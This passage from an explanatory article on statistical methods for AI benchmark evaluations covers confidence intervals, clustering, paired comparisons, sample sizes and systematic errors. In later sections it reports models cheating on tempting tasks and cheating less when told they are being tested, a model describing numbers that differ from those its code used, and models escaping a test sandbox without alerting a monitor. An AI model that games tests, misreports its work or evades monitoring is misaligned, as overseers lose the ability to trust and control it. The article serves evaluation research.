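Neither scale gives a safe upper bound, which a developer needs to rule out a dangerous ability. The model in the first example, with the 4-hour horizon, would still succeed on 9% of 40-hour tasks. It may reliably complete a few of these tasks and fail the rest, rather than have a small chance at each, and a dangerous task could be among the few. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, every attempt had the same result 83% of the time, while METR's curve would predict about 60%. Cotra mentions AI agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra also doubts that the concept of a time horizon works at such lengths, because a project of several months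 can often be split into many short tasks.

A long horizon doesn't guarantee success at ordinary work of that length either. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converted index scores into time horizons and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the conversion, which extends well past the tasks METR has timed, and the companies' tasks and standards differ from METR's. Even so, the horizon is a poor guide to how long a job a manager can hand over without checking the work.

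## Calculating the uncertainty of a score

The basic standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is appropriate when one model answers each of many unrelated items once. Most evaluations are more complicated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to handle the most common complications, and much of today's practice follows it. The paper applies mostly decades-old statistical methods to language models by treating a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar items.

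The steps below combine Miller's advice with later work. They continue the example in which model A answers 180 of 200 items correctly and model B answers 186.

### Step 1: Choose what the score should estimate

A's score of 90% can estimate two quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the model's expected score on these 200 items, and generalized accuracy is its expected score on the wider population of items they represent.

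The two have different standard errors because results vary for two reasons. Some items are harder than others, and a model may answer the same item correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. A's total variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Suppose 0.06 of this lies between items and 0.03 within them, as it would if A always got 168 items right, always got 8 wrong, and got the other 24 right half the time.

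If the evaluator reran the same test, only those 24 items could come out differently, so the error in benchmark accuracy depends only on the variance within items. A fresh draw of items would also contain a different mix of easy and hard ones, so generalized accuracy has both sources of error. With *K* answers to each of *n* items:

standard error for benchmark accuracy = √( within / (*nK*) )

standard error for generalized accuracy = √( (between + within/*K*) / *n* )

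| Answers per item | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 2 | 0.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 0.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.7 points |

Collecting ten answers per item instead of one costs ten times as much and cuts the error in benchmark accuracy by two-thirds. It barely reduces the error in generalized accuracy, which only new items can reduce much. The benefit of repeated answers depends on how much of the variance comes from differences between answers to the same item. In one of Miller's examples, the items' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and two-thirds of the variance lies within items. A second answer to each item then cuts the variance of the generalized score by a third, and four answers per item cut it by half.

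An evaluator can estimate how much of the variance comes from each source by doing a pilot run with at least two answers per item. If a model gets an item right 7 times out of 10, the variance within that item is 0.7 × 0.3 × 10/9, or about 0.23. The average of these variances over all items goes into the formula. With one answer per item, the evaluator cannot separate the two sources and can report only the 2.1 points from the basic formula, which is right for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

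When a model answers each of 200 items ten times, Miller's method for generalized accuracy is to average the answers to each item, then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages. Applying the basic formula to all 2,000 answers as if they were independent gives 0.7 points, which is wrong for both targets.

Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, also reduces the noise within items, but it changes what the evaluation measures. Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a set of true/false questions is spread evenly between one-third and 1. Its expected score is 67%. At a temperature of zero it always gives its likelier answer, so its expected score becomes 75%, and the variance between items grows fivefold.

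Benchmark accuracy is the right quantity to estimate when checking whether someone else can reproduce a score, or whether an update has changed results on a fixed set of items. Most claims about ability need generalized accuracy. The choice can change a conclusion. NIST notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For example, one model might be better than another on the 200 items in a benchmark but no better on 200 similar items.

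Generalized accuracy assumes that benchmark items are a random sample from a larger population, but authors write the items they can think of and reviewers throw some out. The interval therefore describes a hypothetical population of similar items, and a buyer still has to judge whether that population resembles the buyer's own work.

### Step 2: Allow for related items

Benchmark authors often write items in groups. A reading test may have five questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage can get all five wrong. Those five results contain less information than five unrelated ones, but the basic formula treats all results as independent.

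A clustered standard error corrects for this. For each group, the evaluator subtracts the model's average score from each of its results and adds up the differences. The next steps are to square each group's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of items:

clustered standard error = √( sum of squared group totals ) / *n*

Suppose the 200 items are five questions on each of 40 passages. A misses all five questions on two passages and one question on each of ten others, which makes 20 errors. At 90% accuracy, A averages 4.5 correct answers per passage. The two failed passages differ from that average by −4.5, the ten with one error by −0.5, and the remaining 28 by +0.5. The squares of these differences add up to 50 across the 40 passages, so the standard error is √50/200, or 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 from the basic formula. The 200 questions give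 about as much precision as 72 unrelated ones.

Miller found that the effect varies greatly between real benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered error was three times the basic one. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 math questions, each in ten languages, and only 1.1 times as large on the reading test RACE-H. Repeated trials can be even more closely related. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), models played games repeatedly from the same prompts and game histories. Allowing for this widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1.

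*GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that the correction needs about 50 groups. With fewer, clustered errors tend to be too small. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. The 40 passages in the example are slightly too few, so even 3.5 points may be too low.

The choice of how to group questions can matter as much as the choice of formula. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined the top ten models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a 12,032-question test of knowledge in 14 subjects. The test was too small to reliably detect gaps the size of 4 of the 9 between neighboring models when all questions were treated as independent, and 6 of the 9 when questions were grouped by subject. The fourth-ranked model led the fifth by 6.6 points, but mainly because of particular subjects, so detecting a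 gap of that size would take 13,621 questions with grouping, compared with 432 if the questions were treated as independent.

Other groupings gave 5 to 9 unresolved gaps. The highest count came from grouping questions by how many of the ten models answered them correctly. That grouping is hard to defend because groups should reflect how the questions were chosen for the test, and nobody chose them that way. Grouping by passage makes sense because the passages are a sample of those the test writers might have chosen. Subjects are a sample only if the claim extends to subjects outside the test. For a claim about average performance in the test's 14 subjects, the result of 4 out of 9 is more relevant.

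### Step 3: Compare models item by item

If B alone is right on 10 items and A alone on 4, pairing cuts the standard error of B's 3-point lead from 2.8 to about 1.9 points, as in the earlier comparison of first and fifth place. Miller's formula shows that the gain depends on how closely the two models' results are correlated:

paired standard error = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation )

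The correlation between A's and B's results is 0.56, which narrows the 95% confidence interval for B's lead to between −0.7 and +6.7 points. The interval still includes zero. If the correlation were zero, the last term would disappear and the formula would give 2.8 points again.

For right-or-wrong answers, an exact test avoids the normal approximation used for that interval. It leaves out the 186 items on which the models had the same result and treats each of the other 14 as a fair coin toss. If the models were equally good, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4, in either direction, would be 2 × 1,471/16,384, or about 0.18 (the *p*-value).

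The exact test gives *p*-values that are slightly too high, because 14 tosses can split in only a few ways. A common adjustment, called mid-*p*, counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.12 here. In Kotawala's simulations of 500-item tests, mid-*p* detected a real difference in a median of 79% of cases and the exact test in 76%. Either is acceptable if the evaluator chooses it in advance, because the choice of test can change whether a difference is significant. For example, Kotawala found two models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 items, a difference that was significant by one standard test (*p* = 0.049) but not by the exact test (*p* = 0.054).

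Repeated answers help more when comparing two models than when scoring one. Pairing removes much of the variation in difficulty, so noise in the answers makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. In the example, the item-by-item differences have a variance of 0.069. If each model's answers have a within-item variance of 0.03, answer noise accounts for 0.06 of that total. Ten answers per item from each model would then cut the paired standard error from 1.9 points to about 0.9, whereas the standard error of A's generalized score fell only from 2.1 to 1.8. Repeats would help less if each model reliably solved items that the other reliably failed.

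If the items come in groups, the evaluator applies the clustered formula to the differences between the models instead of to one model's results. Miller illustrates both corrections with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon wins on one benchmark by 2.5 points and Dreadnought wins on two others by 3.1 and 2.7 points, but only Galleon's win is statistically significant. It comes from 5,000 questions and has a standard error of 0.7 points. One of Dreadnought's wins comes from only 164 questions, and the other comes from MGSM, where the translations of each question form a group.

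### Step 4: Plan the number of items

The calculation of sample size belongs before the test, but it needs variances from a pilot or an earlier test. The evaluator chooses the smallest gap worth detecting and the power, which is the probability of detecting that gap if it exists. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gap²

A paired comparison uses the variance of the item-by-item differences, which is 0.069 in the example. Detecting a 3-point gap then takes about 600 items. If each model answers a separate sample of items, the two models' variances add up to 0.155, and each sample needs about 1,350 items. The table applies the same calculation to other gaps, assuming that A scores 90% and the models have different results on 7% of items.

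| Gap | Paired items | Items in each separate sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5,500 | 13,500 |
| 2 points | 1,370 | 3,200 |
| 3 points | 600 | 1,350 |
| 5 points | 210 | 430 |

Even with pairing, a test on the original 200 items had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true 3-point gap, so the *p*-value of 0.18 is poor evidence that the models are equally good.

Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The calculation assumes that a model's score on a given question doesn't vary between attempts. Miller achieves this by using the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer as its score, which works only if the model answers without reasoning first. With one ordinary answer per question and Miller's other assumptions unchanged, detecting the same gap takes about 3,900 questions. Fewer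 are needed in the 200-item example because results vary less when scores are near the maximum.

Collecting several answers per item can reduce the number of items a test needs. In Miller's example, a 198-question test can detect a gap of 13.2 points with one answer per question, and 7.5 points with ten. For models A and B, if each has a variance of 0.03 within items, ten answers per item would reduce the number of items needed from 600 to about 130. Each model would have to produce 1,300 answers instead of 600, but that may be worthwhile when experts charge hundreds of dollars to write an item.

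Kotawala applied this kind of calculation to 40 comparisons among five small open models. For 11 of them, the benchmark was too small to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. These included all seven gaps of 2 points or less and none of the gaps above 5 points. Pairing reduced the required number of items by a median factor of 2.15, close to the 2.25 in the example. (Kotawala describes Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired, but Miller's derivation assumes paired data.)

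Three of the five common tools and formulas that Kotawala compared return a number of items that allows for the variance of only one of the two models. Multiplying that number by 1 minus the correlation, to allow for pairing, gives about half the correct number. In the 200-item example, the tools would return about 670 items, and the adjustment would reduce this to about 295 instead of the correct 600. The formula above avoids this error because it uses the variance of the differences directly.

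Comparing several models and checking results repeatedly also increase the number of items needed. Comparing all ten pairs among five models with a Bonferroni correction takes about 1,020 paired items instead of 600. An evaluator who checks the results repeatedly and stops when a difference becomes significant needs a stricter statistical test, because every check is another chance of a false alarm. On MMLU-Pro, a statistical test that stays valid however often someone checks required 2.15 times as many items.

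### Step 5: Adjust for small samples and perfect scores

The usual interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well this approximation works on small benchmarks in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests for each accuracy at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy.

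With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, averaged over all levels of accuracy. The shortfall is worse for strong models. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, the interval from a 100-item test contains it only about 88% of the time. The failures are most obvious at the extremes, where a score of zero or 100% produces an interval of zero width and a nearly perfect score can produce one that extends above 100%.

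Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the results thousands of times, also performed poorly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single score. One is the Wilson interval, which moves the center slightly toward 50%. With *z* = 1.96:

center = ( *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

margin = *z* / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ) × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) )

The other is a Bayesian interval, calculated by treating every accuracy as equally likely at first and then updating on the results. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of a Beta(*s* + 1, *f* + 1) distribution. Most statistical software can calculate these percentiles.

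| Correct answers | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 76.2% to 98.8% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |
| 180 of 200 | 85.8% to 94.2% | 85.1% to 93.4% | 85.1% to 93.4% |

The choice between the usual interval and the Wilson interval makes less than a point of difference for model A's 200 items, but a large difference for 20 items. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the usual interval is safe. An evaluator might as well always use the Wilson interval, since it is just as easy to calculate. Samples can be small even within a large benchmark. FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems, so its scores by category are based on tiny samples.

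The simulations favor the Bayesian method somewhat, because it assumes the same even spread of accuracies that Bowyer and colleagues used to generate the data. They also tried other spreads, under which the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide but generally did no worse than the usual ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Wilson interval contained the true value only 89% of the time in the worst case, which had 11 items and a true accuracy of 95%. In the same simulations, the Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage almost never fell below 95%. This interval is usually wider than necessary, but the extra width may be acceptable when a safety decision depends on the result.

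In 2025, Bowyer and colleagues found that only Bayesian methods worked well for paired comparisons on small samples, but they had tested few alternatives. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many more methods on tests with fewer than 100 items. The Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, and was much faster to compute. It adds one to each of the two counts of disagreement and two to the number of items, then uses the ordinary paired formula. In our example, the adjusted counts are 11 and 5 disagreements in 202 items, which give B's lead an interval of −0.9 to +6.8 points, almost the same as before.

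Arawjo also strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. Kotawala found that a paired bootstrap worked well with 500 items, so the problem seems to be the small samples more than the method. For small groups of related items, Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that represented the groups had the right coverage.

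Rule-out claims often depend on observing zero failures or zero successes. If an evaluator sees no failures in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. With 300 trials, the bound is 0.99%. A system that fails 1% of the time, or around 10,000 times in a million uses, would get through 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time. The same formula applies to successes, so if a model fails all 200 attempts at a dangerous task, the upper 95% bound on its success rate is about 1.5%.

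| Trials without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

*R-BED* (2026), the source of these trial counts, says they apply only if the trials are independent and resemble the system's real use. Ten attempts at each of 30 prompts are not 300 independent trials. If the model always responds to a given prompt the same way, they count as only 30, and the bound is 9.5%. The bound is also of little use for judging deliberate misuse, because attackers search for prompts that cause failures instead of drawing them at random.

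This method is impractical for very rare failures, because showing that harm occurs less than once in 100,000 uses would take about 300,000 clean trials, meaning trials with no harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that, for any maximum number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result isn't informative. A stricter grader that also counts borderline answers can help, because the event being measured is then more common. But if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves well throughout as a result, the trials aren't independent, and running more of them adds little information.

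### Step 6: Consider a hierarchical model

The methods above analyze one score or comparison at a time. A hierarchical model estimates many related quantities together, such as the abilities of several AI models or their scores in several subjects. It treats these quantities as draws from a shared distribution, so the data on each one also inform the estimates of the others.

Keller and colleagues tested this approach on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. Their generalized linear mixed model resembles the item-response model described earlier but also assumes that item difficulties follow a distribution, which they estimated from the data. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals.

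The analysis also divides the variance as in Step 1. The models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, word problems about small tables and judging whether logical arguments are valid. But NIST reports that performance varied more from question to question on the table problems, while answers to the same question varied more on the logic task. An evaluator who wants more precise scores should therefore favor new questions for the table problems and repeated answers for the logic task.

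The UK AI Security Institute developed a Bayesian version for smaller datasets. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) recommends it for evaluations with fewer than 20 results in each group. It works mainly by partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate toward the average, most strongly for the groups with the least data.

Suppose a model averages 90% across many subjects but scores 70% on the 20 items in one of them. The standard error of that subject's score is about 10 points. If accuracy typically varies by 5 points between subjects, a simple version of partial pooling moves the estimate from 70% to about 86%, or to 80% if accuracy typically varies by 10 points. The analyst can estimate this variation from the data when there are many subjects, but with only two or three, the result depends heavily on the prior, which is what the analyst assumed before seeing the data.

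Partial pooling can be a problem for safety work. If a model is unusually good at one dangerous task, pooling lowers its estimated success rate on that task toward its average on the others. The evaluator should also report the unpooled result.

A worked example in *HiBayES* shows how easily a choice of which average to report can be mistaken for a statistical correction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. The average over all items is about 78%, mostly because there are more reasoning items. The hierarchical model puts overall performance halfway between the two domains, at about 66%. Luettgau and colleagues present the lower figure as correcting an overestimate, but both are legitimate averages with different weights. Someone who uses Claude mainly for reasoning may find 78% more relevant.

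Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the agents either passed every attempt or failed every one. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a flexible distribution, predicted the results better than a standard model. When results look like this, more attempts at the same tasks add almost nothing to the precision of generalized accuracy, because there is little variance within tasks.

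Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is unsafe. It treats the models as equal if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, but an interval can be wide simply because there is little data. A model that gets 17 of 20 items right has a Wilson interval of about 64% to 95%, which contains model A's whole interval, but 20 items are too few to show that the two are equal. A better test is to choose in advance the largest gap that wouldn't matter, such as 2 points, and check whether the whole interval for the difference between the models lies between −2 and +2 points.

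Hierarchical models need more checking than a formula does. The analyst has to confirm that the fitting procedure has reached a stable answer and that the assumptions suit the data. For example, Mandujano Reyes points out that a mixed model typically assumes the questions about one passage are as closely related as the questions about any other. If some passages have nearly identical questions and others have varied ones, the clustered standard error from Step 2 handles the difference directly, while the mixed model only approximates it. A large disagreement between the two methods is a reason to look more closely at the data.

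A hierarchical model would add assumptions but little benefit to the single comparison of A and B on 200 items. It is worthwhile when an evaluation has many models, subjects or scaffolds and few results for each combination. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) used one to analyze 29,923 results from 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks, where many combinations had few results. The hierarchical model could separate a model's general ability from how well it suited a particular benchmark or scaffold, which a single standard error cannot do.

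## Errors that a confidence interval leaves out

Suppose model A's true accuracy is 94%, but a badly worded prompt lowers its expected score to 90%. If A scores exactly 90% on 200 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from 85.8% to 94.2% and just includes the true 94%. The same score on 2,000 items would give a narrower interval, from 88.7% to 91.3%, that excludes the true accuracy.

Adding more items of the same kind reduces random error, which pushes some results up and others down, but not systematic error, which pushes the average in one direction. The methods in the previous section, including hierarchical models, measure only variation in the data. If every answer came from one prompt, the data contain no information about how the model would have done with other prompts.

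NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks warns that differences in prompt format or test environment "may introduce random or systematic variations" (quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026). *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* adds hardware and AI judges as sources of variation, and argues that the statistical tools to deal with these sources already exist but few evaluators use them consistently.

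### Runs that differ under the same settings

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where it should always pick the most likely next word. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model picks, and an agent that starts differently may then take quite different actions.

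Such differences, together with ordinary random sampling, can matter a lot. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found mixed results in 17% of cases where a model attempted the same task repeatedly.

If the differences are independent from item to item, the usual interval for generalized accuracy includes them. It leaves out anything that affects a whole run at once, such as an overloaded server or a website that is down. An evaluator can check for such effects by repeating the whole test on several days. With the within-item variance assumed earlier, A's score should vary by about 1.2 points between runs. A much larger spread means something is affecting many items together, possibly a change in the served system.

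### Consistency and accuracy in the Princeton study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how far agents' reliability has kept up with their accuracy. The work they described to NIST in March covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. The later conference version covers 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and corrects an earlier version's consistency calculation.

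The agents worked on GAIA and on 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from an airline's customers. (τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24.) Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, injected faults into 20% of tool calls, and changed details such as date formats. They also asked the agents to rate their confidence after each task. From all this they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

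| Group | What the metrics cover | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, cost | Outcomes varied for all models; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed formats, reworded instructions | Most models coped with faults and formats; rewording hurt some much more than others |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches accuracy on average, whether it separates successes from failures, and a combined score | The first improved in recent models; the second improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
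| Safety | Rule-breaking and its severity | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the commonest violation |

The outcome metric measures consistency separately from accuracy. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the task's consistency is (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five attempts at a task, five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while one with a 60% chance on every task would score about 0.04 over many attempts. Both are 60% accurate, but a user can learn which tasks the first agent fails and avoid giving it those.

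Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability, an average of the first three groups, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but not significantly more consistent on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent with 90% accuracy and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

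When accuracy is very high, consistency can't fall far below it. By the formula, an agent that is 95% accurate must have a consistency of at least 0.81, whereas one that is 60% accurate could score as low as 0.04. With only five attempts, the metric also overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

The study can't show how much of the variation comes from hardware. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so those models' results include random sampling. The live web pages that GAIA agents browsed and the simulated customer's behavior in τ-bench could also have changed between runs. The 26 τ-bench tasks are too few to detect small differences between models. At 70% accuracy, the standard error for generalized accuracy is about 9 percentage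 points if the uncertainty in an agent's average over repeated runs comes mostly from which tasks are in the test.

### Prompts, answer formats and scaffolds

Most leading models in the Princeton study lost little accuracy on τ-bench when the instructions changed, but several lost a lot on GAIA. τ-bench allows only a narrow set of valid actions, which limits the effect of a misreading. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can start a different web search, and every later step builds on that search.

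Test questions are hard to reword without changing their difficulty. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, adding typos and abbreviations like those of real users. One sample question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Its reworded version names both France and Paris, which completes two of the agent's steps. The robustness metric also can't show improvements, because it divides accuracy after rewording by accuracy before and caps the result at 1. Even if rewording had no effect, chance would push some ratios below 1, and the cap would keep the rest from exceeding it. An evaluator who copies this method should read the new prompts and report gains as well as losses.

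Adding one sentence to a task can change the results substantially. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating, and added a line at the start saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, and Fable 5.1's from 57% to 53%. The line doubled the gap between the two models, from 23 points to 46.

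A scoring program may reject a correct answer because it is in the wrong format. This probably helps explain why two evaluation setups ranked models so differently on the four strict-format benchmarks mentioned earlier. Evaluators can find this error by reading a sample of rejected answers, then rerunning the test with a worked example of the format.

Scaffolds can matter even more. In Nadgir and colleagues' CORE-Bench study, changing the scaffold reduced GPT-5.4's score by almost half. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark, so their reliability rankings might change with a different one. They also stopped GAIA tasks after ten minutes, which could penalize a model that works slowly but well. An evaluator can check for a budget effect by raising the limit on time or spending until the score stops rising. The scaffold should stay the same during this check, or the two effects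 can't be separated.

### A 3-point gap and a 4-point shift

Suppose the evaluator who tested models A and B now tries a second prompt, which asks for the final answer on a separate line. A gains 4 points and B gains nothing:

| | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 90% | 93% | +3 points |
| Second prompt | 94% | 93% | −1 point |

A's score could have risen by chance, since its answers vary even with the same prompt. With the variance assumed earlier, the difference between two such runs has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The 4-point rise is more than twice that, so the change of prompt probably caused it. Repeating both runs would help confirm this.

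More items wouldn't resolve the conflict. If 2,000 items gave the same percentages, the interval for B's lead would be about +1.8 to +4.2 points with the first prompt and −2.2 to +0.2 with the second. Each interval could be correct for its own prompt, but it would be a mistake to report the first as evidence that B is better in general.

A shift only affects a comparison if it differs between the models. If the second prompt had raised both scores by 4 points, B would still lead by 3. But the shift could determine whether a model is approved. If a buyer required a score of at least 92%, A would fail with one prompt and pass with the other.

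### Graders that make mistakes

Random marking mistakes can produce a systematic error. Suppose an AI grader reverses 5% of its marks at random. If 90% of model A's answers are right, the grader wrongly rejects 4.5% of the answers and wrongly accepts 0.5%, so A's score falls to 86%. Model B's score falls from 93% to 88.7%. Stronger models lose more because they have more right answers that can be marked wrong.

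Grading the same answers twice will reveal an inconsistent grader, but not one that makes the same mistake both times. To catch repeated mistakes, people have to grade some of the answers too. The automated judge tried on the Remote Labor Index gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that people did.

If people's marks are reliable, the evaluator can use them to correct the score. Let *a* be the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts:

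corrected score = (measured score − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

In the example, *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.05, so A's corrected score is (0.86 − 0.05)/0.90, or 90%. Both *a* and *b* should be measured on the same model and kind of item as the score, since a grader may mark one model's style more leniently than another's.

It is hard to find enough wrong answers to estimate *b* precisely. Among 100 of A's answers, only about 10 are wrong. If the grader accepts 1 of those 10, the Wilson interval for *b* runs from 2% to 40%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced a similar problem with an automated monitor that looks for cheating in tests. It collected cases of cheating that people had found by hand and counted how many the monitor missed. This provides enough cases, but they may be the easiest to spot. AISI sensibly treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

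Human checkers can be wrong too. When an AI grader flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, peralice skimmed the runs and at first suspected the grader was faulty, because the model's explanations seemed honest. A closer look showed that the numbers Fable reported using differed slightly from those in its code. People who check a grader should compare the model's actions with its description of them.

Evaluators can also introduce bias when they convert a grader's marks into a score. In the Princeton study, the researchers told GPT-4o to rate the severity of errors from 0 to 10, where 6 to 8 meant "high". They then counted scores of 6 to 8 as medium, and counted most of the scores they had defined as medium as low. This may partly explain why they found that most violations were mild.

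### Runs that disappear from the average

Agents crash, run out of time or refuse, and an evaluator may leave those runs out. Suppose A gets 180 of 200 items right, gets 10 wrong and crashes on the other 10. Leaving out the crashes raises its score from 90% to 94.7% (180/190), which puts it ahead of B's 93%. Dropping a run is harmless only if the reason is unrelated to how the model would have done, but hard tasks cause more crashes than easy ones.

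Refusals had a large effect in one of AISI's recent safety tests. Researchers told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives results for the weakest sandbox. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried. Earlier models did so in less than 15%.

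But Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all its runs. It escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of runs when refusals are included. The 45% rate is better evidence of what the model can do, while the 16% rate is better evidence of what it did when asked. Neither shows how often it would have succeeded if it had tried every time. That rate would be 16% if every refused run had failed and 80% if every one had succeeded. Evaluators can calculate both limits whenever they know how many runs are missing and why.

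### Adding these errors to a result

An evaluator can measure a prompt's effect by varying the prompt deliberately. Suppose models A and B answer the same 200 items with five prompts, and B's lead is 3, −1, 2, 4 and 0 points. The average lead is 1.6 points, with a standard deviation of 2.1. Some of this spread comes from noise in the answers, which alone would make the lead vary by about 1.7 points.

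The standard error of the average lead has two parts. The spread over five prompts contributes 2.1/√5, or 0.9 points. The choice of items contributes about 0.7 points, based on the variance left after removing answer noise in the earlier example. Together they give a standard error of √(0.9² + 0.7²), or 1.1 points. With only five prompts, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to about 2.25, so the interval runs from −1.0 to +4.2 points.

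That interval is narrower than the −0.7 to +6.7 points from a single prompt, even though it includes an extra source of error, because each model has now given 1,000 answers. Five runs with one prompt would have produced as many answers without measuring the effect of the prompt's wording. Evaluators who plan to repeat a test should therefore usually vary the wording between runs and keep a few exact repeats to measure the noise.

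The same approach works for scaffolds, graders and budgets if every model runs with every combination of them. The evaluator can then split the variance by source. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of analysis to find out whether one agent is better overall or just suited to particular tasks. With only two scaffolds, a standard deviation means little, so reporting both results is clearer.

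The interval covers only prompts like the five that the evaluator tried. A buyer who has already settled on a prompt and scaffold should test only those. The average across prompts is the wrong figure for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because someone seeking dangerous help will use whichever prompt and scaffold work best. For that claim, the evaluator should find the strongest setup on one set of items and report its score on a separate set.

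### Models that recognize a test

If a model can distinguish a test from real use, it may behave differently in the test, and its score will then be a biased measure of how it behaves in real use. The model may detect a test from an implausible scenario, a temptation that is too convenient, or a task that resembles a known benchmark.

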